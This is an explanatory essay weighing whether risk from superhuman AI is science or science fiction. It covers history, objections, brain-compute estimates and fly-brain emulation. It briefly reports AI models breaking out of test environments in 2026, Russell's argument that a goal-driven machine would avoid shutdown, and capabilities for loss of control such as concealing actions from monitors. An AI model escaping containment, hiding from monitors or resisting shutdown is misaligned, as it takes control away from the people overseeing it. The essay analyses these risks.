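# Is the Risk from Advanced AI Science or Science Fiction? Whether Intelligence Can Be Built and Can Far Exceed Ours

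## What is claimed, and what "science fiction" means as an objection

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines to do things that require thought in people, such as solving problems, using language and making plans. Since the early days of electronic computers, about seventy-five years ago, some scientists have argued that machines could one day match people at all of this and then far surpass them, with consequences that people might not survive. Others consider the idea science fiction, and researchers who build AI are on both sides of the argument.

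Human-level AI is AI that can do almost everything a person can do with the mind. Surveys define it in several ways, and respondents' answers change with the definition. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it exceeds them in only one field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Many leading researchers warned of extinction in a one-sentence statement in 2023.

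### Four separate claims

People tend to accept or reject the idea whole. It is easier to judge in pieces, because it contains four propositions and a reasonable person can stop after any of them:

1. People can build intelligence outside biology.
2. The human level is not a ceiling, and the room above it is large.
3. Such systems could arrive within decades, or sooner.
4. They would endanger people.

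The later claims on the list require more assumptions. Building intelligence outside biology requires only that nothing about living tissue is essential to thinking. That is a question for physics, neuroscience and philosophy, and the answer doesn't tell us when it will happen. For machines to far exceed human intelligence, evolution must also have stopped well short of what matter can do. The claim about decades adds assumptions about engineering, money and the pace of research, none of which follow from physics. The claim about danger adds assumptions about what such systems would aim at and whether people could correct or stop them. It doesn't depend on the date, so someone who expects superintelligence in three centuries can still expect it to be dangerous.

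Someone can be almost certain that machine intelligence is possible and still not expect it to cause a catastrophe within decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gives a 95% chance that intelligence can be built outside biology, 90% that there is large room above the human level if so, 60% that it arrives within decades if both hold, and 30% that it leads to a catastrophe if all three do. Multiplied together, these give about a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is low but well above zero.

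The physicist Stephen Hawking made all four claims within a few pages of his last book, and the support for them is uneven. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, Hawking (2018) sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and believes evolution allows no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and ours. He concludes that computers can in principle emulate human intelligence, or better it. The inference is valid, but he offers both premises as beliefs, and a critic can reject either. He is cautious about dates, saying that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they will probably overtake people at some point in the next hundred years. His argument for the danger relies mostly on an analogy with ants.

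### Where the idea came from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test. He thought that answering the question from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. The imitation game, as he called it, in effect tests whether a machine can answer questions by teleprinter as a human would. This made the first proposition a question about performance.

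A year later he went much further. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes Turing's view that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing was vague about timing. According to the essay *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He also mentioned, with approval, Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which machines threaten to supersede people, so the idea was openly linked to fiction from the start.

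I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, was bolder about dates. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed 1978. He added that he might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines with a huge memory and a modicum of intelligence, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. His widely quoted paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and remarked: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take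 science fiction seriously." He later advised on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Good thought that human survival depended on the early construction of a machine far more intelligent than people. He also made the benefit conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later readers often treat his paper as a warning, and people now draw nearly the opposite practical conclusion from the same enormous gap between machine and human intelligence.

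Vernor Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. According to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote in print about what he called the Singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Ten years later he presented a longer version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. It forecast that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, after which existing models of the future would stop working. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for three decades, and to avoid being one more of them he gave dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

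By 2014, more eminent people were making the case in newspapers. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) opened *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas about a superintelligent machine. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" was tempting but could be humanity's worst mistake. The four were the physicists Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. They argued that no physical law rules out arrangements of particles that compute better than the human brain. Hawking used the point again in 2018. It removes one obstacle to the second proposition, but something physically possible can still be out of reach for a very long time.

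### Snails, ants and gorillas

The popular version of the claim is that machines may one day exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed insects. This version seems to combine two remarks by Hawking, each about a different animal.

Hawking's comparisons to snails and ants both appear in an October 2015 question-and-answer session, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, and again in the 2018 book. Hawking said that if AI becomes better than people at designing AI, the result may be machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. He used the ants to show that harm doesn't require malice. Somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without hating ants, and he argued that a very competent system with the wrong goals could treat people the same way. Neither claim implies the other, since a machine that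 far above us could take good care of us, and a much smaller gap could be enough for disaster.

Other writers used different animals to make different points. Vinge compared the coming change to the difference between humans and the lower animals, meaning that people could not foresee what would follow. He called a human-equivalent mind running much faster "weak superhumanity". To show how strong superhumanity differs, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of it would produce any human insight. A contributor to *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* thought people might be "as ants" to later intelligences and still predict some of their behaviour. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, used a chimpanzee to argue that the everyday scale of intelligence, from "village idiot" to Einstein, covers a tiny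 range of possible brain designs.

None of these comparisons is a measurement, because no one has a scale that covers snails, people and software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 2015 that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. The writer Mike Brock replies in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that this comparison depicts helplessness without establishing which capacities would put people in that position. An argument would have to name what the machine can accomplish, then explain how that would give it power over people who resist. That seems right, and it means the animal comparisons can explain the claim but evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

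### Five objections under one name

"Science fiction" can mean at least five things as an objection, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Calling superhuman AI "science fiction" can mean that it is *impossible*. AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford, came close to this claim when its report found "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The phrase "on the horizon" is a separate objection about timing. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, complained that the report gave no argument for impossibility, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, holds a related view: intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answers that chimpanzees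 probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this has helped them very little.

It can also mean *unsupported*, in that nothing forbids the thing but nobody has given good reason to expect it. This is Brock's complaint and part of the philosopher Luciano Floridi's, who wrote in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) that "true AI", the kind in films, is "utterly implausible". Objections of this sort are the most likely to be weakened by new developments, because a judgement based on what machines can do in one year needs revising when they can do more. Floridi illustrated the state of AI with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours.

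A third group accepts the possibility but considers it *too remote* to matter. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. He also thinks Ng's comparison is a poor one, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

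The objection that the risk is *untestable* is harder to answer. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Insiders' estimates of p(doom), a person's own probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, support this. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, says only that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10% to 20%, and calls all such numbers, his own included, a "wild guess". The estimates also refer to different outcomes, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. But although nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, it doesn't follow that nothing about the event can be tested.

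Last, "science fiction" can mean a *distraction*. Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room where people panic about monsters when they could turn on the light and avoid the furniture. He wants people to focus on the "actual challenges" of the smart technologies already in use. This objection concerns priorities, so it could hold even if all four propositions were true, provided the present harms were urgent enough or nobody could do anything useful about the future ones. As an argument against the danger itself, the comparison is circular, because its premise is that the room contains no monsters.

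### How a risk without precedent can be credible

Several of these objections rest on a simpler thought, that nothing like this has ever happened. Russell has heard people argue that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. Good described similar reasoning in 1962, recalling that most scientists had once denied that intelligent machinery was feasible out of what he called "primitive scientific induction".

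This reasoning would dismiss every new danger in advance. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and a sceptic about superintelligence, opens his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) with a good counterexample. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei forced together hard enough become magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. The question was whether that reaction could sustain itself. No atmosphere had ever burned this way, but the physicists at Los Alamos took the worry seriously, did the analysis and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

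The worry was scientific because it had a known mechanism, indirect evidence about each step of that mechanism, and a prediction that the test could have refuted. Russell's asteroid example has the same features. Gravity is well understood, old craters are evidence of earlier impacts, and an orbit that astronomers calculate today could prove wrong next month.

The risk from AI has a proposed mechanism and some indirect evidence. Russell argues that a machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever the objective is, because it can't achieve anything while switched off. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those events show that containment can fail, but not that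 a system could hold out against determined people. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgement that current systems can't bring about a loss of human control. To do that, an AI would need to be far better at carrying out long plans unaided, concealing what it does from the people who monitor it, getting into the systems that run things in the real world, and withstanding attempts to switch it off. Researchers can test for all of these abilities.

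The predictions can fail, and one already has, since Good's machine did not arrive by 1978. Vinge also described what failure would look like. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and the runaway would never come.

Ceglowski points out that the Los Alamos physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence, so nobody can settle the question of AI risk by calculation. This is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, including very small ones.

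### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" soon, and said that some people in the field believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. According to Fortune, which carried the Associated Press report, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon also accused Anthropic of racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory.

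Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

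ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), another Associated Press report, records that President Donald Trump responded on September 14 with a post calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" "a HOAX". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarm. Trump also likened the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. If anything, the comparison makes the warnings about AI look better supported than they are, since climate science has a mechanism that physicists can calculate and decades of predictions to check.

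"Hoax" is an accusation of deceit, which is separate from the five objections. A milder version is the suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt". Motive matters when the evidence is one person's word, as much of Coxon's was, but it matters far less for a break-in that outsiders can investigate. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to criticize their business sense, but his question is also an argument against the marketing theory.

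In his posts, he disputed the danger but largely did not challenge the other three propositions. He claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and he opposes limits on AI partly because they could let China overtake the United States. Neither position makes much sense unless the technology is powerful.

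## The case that intelligence can be built outside biology

Hawking based the first of the four propositions, that people can build intelligence outside biology, on two beliefs about earthworms. A more careful argument starts from the human brain, which is a physical system that produces intelligence. Computers can simulate physical processes as accurately as the purpose requires, so a good enough simulation of a brain would answer questions, make plans and learn from mistakes as a brain does. If those premises are true, intelligence doesn't require living tissue.

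The argument supports substrate independence, the claim that intelligence depends on how a process is organised and not on the material it runs on. It addresses only whether intelligence outside biology is possible. The leading AI companies are not trying to simulate brains, and the argument doesn't require them to, because a single intelligent system without living tissue would prove that possibility.

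### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), set out the premises one by one, so that critics could see exactly what they had to reject. He counts as AI any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person. His argument from emulation runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
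3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are events or choices that would keep people from using the capacity, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

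The step from emulation to AI is almost automatic, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces behaviour by definition. Most of biology supports the claim that the brain is a machine, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that people will be able to emulate it. Chalmers derives this from physics, arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic processes as closely as anyone likes and that a brain consists of such processes. One commentator denied even this, in one of the 26 commentaries on the paper, which Chalmers answered in *The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012). Even if it's true, simulating a brain atom by atom is far beyond any computer that engineers can foresee, so whether people could emulate a brain within centuries depends on how much detail they can leave out.

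A brain simulation can certainly leave out some physical details. Brains are noisy, and small differences in their state can grow, so a simulation of a particular person would soon stop matching that person second by second. That divergence wouldn't by itself make the simulation less intelligent. If the person's own morning were rerun with one molecule out of place, it might diverge too, and the person would be no less intelligent. Similarly, weather models can't forecast a given day two months ahead, but they still produce realistic storms.

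Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so an opponent has to claim that evolution had supernatural help, used processes that nobody can mechanise, or was extraordinarily lucky.

The serious possibility is that evolution got lucky. Any creature able to ask how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve, whether such planets are common or one in a trillion, so we can't infer from our existence how easy the process was. People also can't always reproduce what nature made without foresight. The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), points out that researchers have tried for seventy years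 to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry, and that the problem has come to look harder as they learned more. He uses this to argue against the idea of self-improving AI, but it seems to fit the evolutionary argument better. It counts much more against building intelligence before long than against building it at all, since few biologists think that cells contain anything beyond chemistry.

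Chalmers acknowledged in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

### Multiple realisability and the Church–Turing thesis

A person can add seven and five using fingers, an abacus or a silicon chip and get the same answer. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that the same process can be carried out in different materials. Hilary Putnam applied the idea to minds in the 1960s, arguing that an octopus and a person could both be in pain although their nervous systems are very different.

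A computer simulation can do what the original does when the output is information. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player plays real chess. But a simulated storm gets nothing wet, and a simulated stomach digests no food. Much of the disagreement about machine intelligence is over whether thinking is more like the calculator or the storm. The calculator seems to be the right comparison for producing an answer, a plan or computer code, but it is much less clear that it is the right comparison for feeling pain.

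People often cite the Church–Turing thesis here, and often take it to prove more than it does. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately gave exact definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and the two definitions cover the same functions. Turing's used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. The thesis is that such a machine can compute anything a person could work out by following explicit rules, given unlimited paper and time. Turing also showed that one such machine, with the right program, can imitate any other. Computer programs are therefore substrate independent, meaning that any general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can run any program that another can.

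The thesis doesn't imply that the brain is a computer, because it covers only what a clerk can do by following rules, and a brain might do something that no list of rules captures. The idea that a computer can simulate every physical process is a separate and stronger claim about physics. It has good support, since physicists compute from the known laws all the time, but nobody has proved it. Neither claim concerns speed, so a simulation that is possible in principle could take longer than the age of the universe to run.

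Chalmers's argument would hold even if the brain turned out not to be a computer in Turing's sense. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but allowed that it may work below the level of symbols, for example through networks of simple connected units. Today's AI systems are built from such networks.

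### How much computing power would match a brain

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He counts computation in floating point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation.

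A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), gives the main calculation. A human brain has about 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Carlsmith estimates that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal on the neuron that receives it, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron for working out when it should fire, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He thinks learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling probably don't add much, though he is less sure about learning.

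Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. The range is wide because neuroscientists don't know which details of the brain matter. Scaling up from one artificial network that closely imitates a single neuron gives about 10²¹ for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and many duplicate each other's work, so a program might not have to model each one.

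Carlsmith also checked the result in other ways. Scaling up from computer models of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, gives a wide range of 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, depending on the model. The brain's energy supply gives a more useful limit. In physics, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, it needs at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second to match the brain. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive, but he thinks the true figure is unlikely to exceed the limit.

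All these figures are estimates of what would be enough. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that 100,000 bricks will make a bridge but not whether half as many would do.

When Carlsmith was writing, a $10,000 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. According to NVIDIA's specifications, one of its current Rubin chips performs 4 × 10¹⁵ on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work, which is four times his best guess for a whole brain. Training can be compared with a lifetime of learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at his best guess a thirty-year-old's brain has done the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4, roughly 500 times as much.

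| FLOP per second to match a brain | Rubin chips required | Grok 4's training, in 30-year brain lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end) | 1/400 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (best guess) | 1/4 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 25 | 5 |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance of needing more) | 250,000 | 1/2,000 |

Newer training runs may well be larger. Developers often disclose so little that Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers some figures from the models' performance. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026.

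The chip column understates what matching a brain would take, because it counts only arithmetic and a computer also needs memory. A brain model that stored one byte per synapse would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take about 350 to 3,500 chips, even if a quarter of one chip could do the arithmetic. That many chips would still be a small part of a modern data centre.

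### Why the right program doesn't come with the hardware

A Rubin chip with its memory full of random numbers would perform just as many operations per second but do nothing useful. A brain's abilities depend on how evolution and experience have arranged it, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Carlsmith repeatedly says that his numbers assume the right software, which "may be very hard to create". Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

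Developers now find programs mostly by training, which means running a system over and over and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the results. Training takes far more computation than using the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image but took a billion times as much to train. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, trained on about five million games.

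Training can turn computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. But the amount of computing power isn't enough to predict what abilities the software will have. Going by Carlsmith's best guess at how much computation a brain does, Grok 4's training used as much as 500 people's brains do in thirty years, and the result still didn't match one person at everything. Perhaps the training method was much less efficient than a brain at learning. Or perhaps a newborn's brain already contains a great deal that came from evolution, which a count of thirty years leaves out.

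### Copying a fly

Scientists can also test the argument directly by copying a nervous system in software and checking whether the copy behaves like the original. They have got furthest with the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They have used electron microscope images to make a connectome of its central brain, which is a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a model of 127,400 neurons with about 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron is very simple. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. The team did not train the model on behaviour, but took nearly all the settings from earlier measurements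 and chose only one themselves, the strength of a single synapse.

When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that raises the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, so the result depended on how this particular brain is organised. In another test, they used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make the proboscis extend if activated. It predicted that 11 would, and 10 of those did when the researchers activated the same cells in live flies with light. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 made the proboscis extend.

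The model also correctly predicted something nobody knew. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong. Live flies behaved as predicted in both cases. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% held. That slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because one test covered 106 cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis, so "nothing happens" was an easy guess. Excluding that test, 84% held.

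Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so a neuron that quiets others often has no activity to reduce, and the model gets such neurons wrong. The model also leaves out neuropeptides (slower chemical messengers that act over longer distances), direct electrical junctions, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. One neuron that the model got wrong seems to depend on neuropeptides.

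In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited system. Every 15 milliseconds, signals from the body update the brain model, and a handful of output neurons, out of the more than a thousand in a real fly, then steer the body. The engineers set the strength of these links between brain and body by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, handle the walking. The simulated eyes work, but they have little effect on the fly's behavior. Learning and hunger are largely missing.

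A team led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded within two weeks. They connected the connectome of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body and used deep learning to train the combination until it could move the body, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes. A fly body that moves convincingly is poor evidence that a copied fly brain is controlling it, because enough training can make the wrong brain move it too. A blog post, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, suggests better evidence, such as the pattern of activity by which a real fly keeps track of which way it is facing. The 2024 study is more convincing than the 2026 video because it included tests with shuffled wiring and checked its predictions on live animals.

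The maps continue to improve. A connectome of the fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that local circuits share control of behaviour with the brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a complete connectome of a male fly and a dataset of both activity and wiring in one young zebrafish's brain. Having both should help, because wiring alone doesn't show what the neurons do. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. A human brain has almost 800,000 times as many neurons as the fly model. So far the experiments support the emulation argument for a few simple behaviours in a very small brain.

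### Is living matter essential?

Some objections to machine intelligence concern only consciousness or understanding, not competent performance. A conscious system has experiences, and a system with understanding grasps what its words and symbols mean. A system performs competently if it does a task well, whatever goes on inside it.

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in his own language. When people pass in questions in Chinese, the man matches the shapes against the rules, copies out other shapes and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, which in brains comes from the causal powers of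 their biology. He left open whether something non-living could have such powers.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years. Their dispute doesn't affect whether a machine can perform competently, because Searle assumes from the start that the room gives good answers. If following the rulebook also produced sound plans for a cyberattack, the plans would work whether or not the man or the room understood them.

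Ned Block, another philosopher, imagined a machine that simply looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. It would seem intelligent without thinking, although the list would not fit in a universe the size of ours. Chalmers believes that a system that copies the brain's internal structure, and not just its outputs, would also have the inner aspects of a mind. But he sets the issue aside by defining intelligence through behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

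A computer program can move from one machine to another, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain can't be cleanly divided into program and hardware, because what neurons do is bound up with keeping themselves and the body alive. This weakens a popular thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons one by one with artificial parts that do exactly the same thing. A part that did everything a neuron does, including its chemistry, might have to be a living cell. But Seth's argument is mainly about consciousness, which he separates from intelligence, and he doubts that making machines more intelligent will make them conscious.

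The fly model provides some evidence for both sides. It leaves out metabolism entirely and still predicts much of what the feeding circuit does. But some of its errors come from missing chemistry, so biological detail affects behaviour. A better model could include more of that chemistry, but it would need more computing power.

A machine may also be able to perform the same tasks as a brain without copying biology. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* IBM's Deep Blue found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat. On this view, the danger depends on whether machines can predict and steer events, and a machine could do both without any conscious experience.

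### Does thought need a body?

Klainerman argues that human thought depends on living in a body, and that perception, movement, effort and emotion shape it. He doesn't think cameras and mechanical limbs would give a machine "hunger, pain, fears and desire". Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out how a new idea first took shape. He adds that taste, wisdom, faith and moral sense don't appear reducible to algorithms.

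He is probably right that a machine without a body would lack much of what it is like to be human, but that doesn't mean it would lack human abilities. He himself expects machines to increasingly outperform people at tasks traditionally regarded as measures of intelligence. If they do this without hunger or pain, then those tasks don't require either. He still claims that choosing worthwhile questions and inventing new concepts do require hunger and pain, which researchers can check by watching what machines produce in mathematics and other fields.

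The human evidence on whether a mind needs a body is ambiguous. Hawking did much of his physics almost completely paralysed, which suggests that a mind doesn't need a working body from moment to moment. But he had grown up able to move, so his case doesn't show whether a mind needs a body to develop. If a machine turns out to need a body, engineers can give it a real or simulated one. The new maps of the fly's whole nervous system mean that a faithful emulation would have to include more than the brain, which makes the task larger but not different in kind.

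### Is the mind wholly physical?

The emulation argument's first premise is false if a nonphysical part of the mind affects what people do. Klainerman holds that objective reality extends beyond the physical world. His main example is mathematics, whose objects we reach through the mind rather than the senses, though they constrain our reasoning as firmly as physical objects constrain our actions. He also argues that neuroscientists can match experiences to brain activity without explaining the experiences, just as a description of a computer's hardware doesn't explain the logic or meaning of its software. He compares this to a radio, where damaging the circuits stops the music even though the music comes from somewhere else.

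The analogies don't help him much. Software is the standard example of substrate independence because it can move from one machine to another. People build radios, so if the brain were a receiver, engineers might be able to build another one. Chalmers notes that nonphysical processes, if they exist, might also be open to emulation or artificial creation, though he doesn't think this is obvious. Brain injuries are also hard to reconcile with the radio analogy. A damaged radio plays a worse version of the same programme, whereas damage to particular parts of the brain can take away the ability to recognise faces or change a person's character.

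The mathematical example doesn't rule out machines either. A pocket calculator gets sums right, so a physical device can conform to mathematical facts, even though numbers may well exist independently of the physical world.

His objection about consciousness is stronger. Some enthusiasts expect consciousness to "emerge" once machines are complex enough, and he objects that this only gives the mystery a scientific-sounding name unless someone can describe the process. That seems fair, but the emulation argument doesn't depend on consciousness emerging, so a reader can accept both.

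A nonphysical part of the mind would block the argument only if it changed which neurons fire in a way that no device could reproduce. Neuroscientists haven't found neurons firing in ways that physical causes can't explain, though they are far from being able to check a whole brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence for such an influence. In 2010, he wouldn't call the matter entirely settled, because scientists knew so little about the brain and consciousness.

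## Attempts to prove that machines cannot match people

Most objections to machine intelligence give reasons for doubt, but a few critics claim to have proved that machines cannot match people, or to have found a barrier in principle that no engineering could overcome. A valid proof would outweigh any number of impressive demonstrations if its premises were true.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

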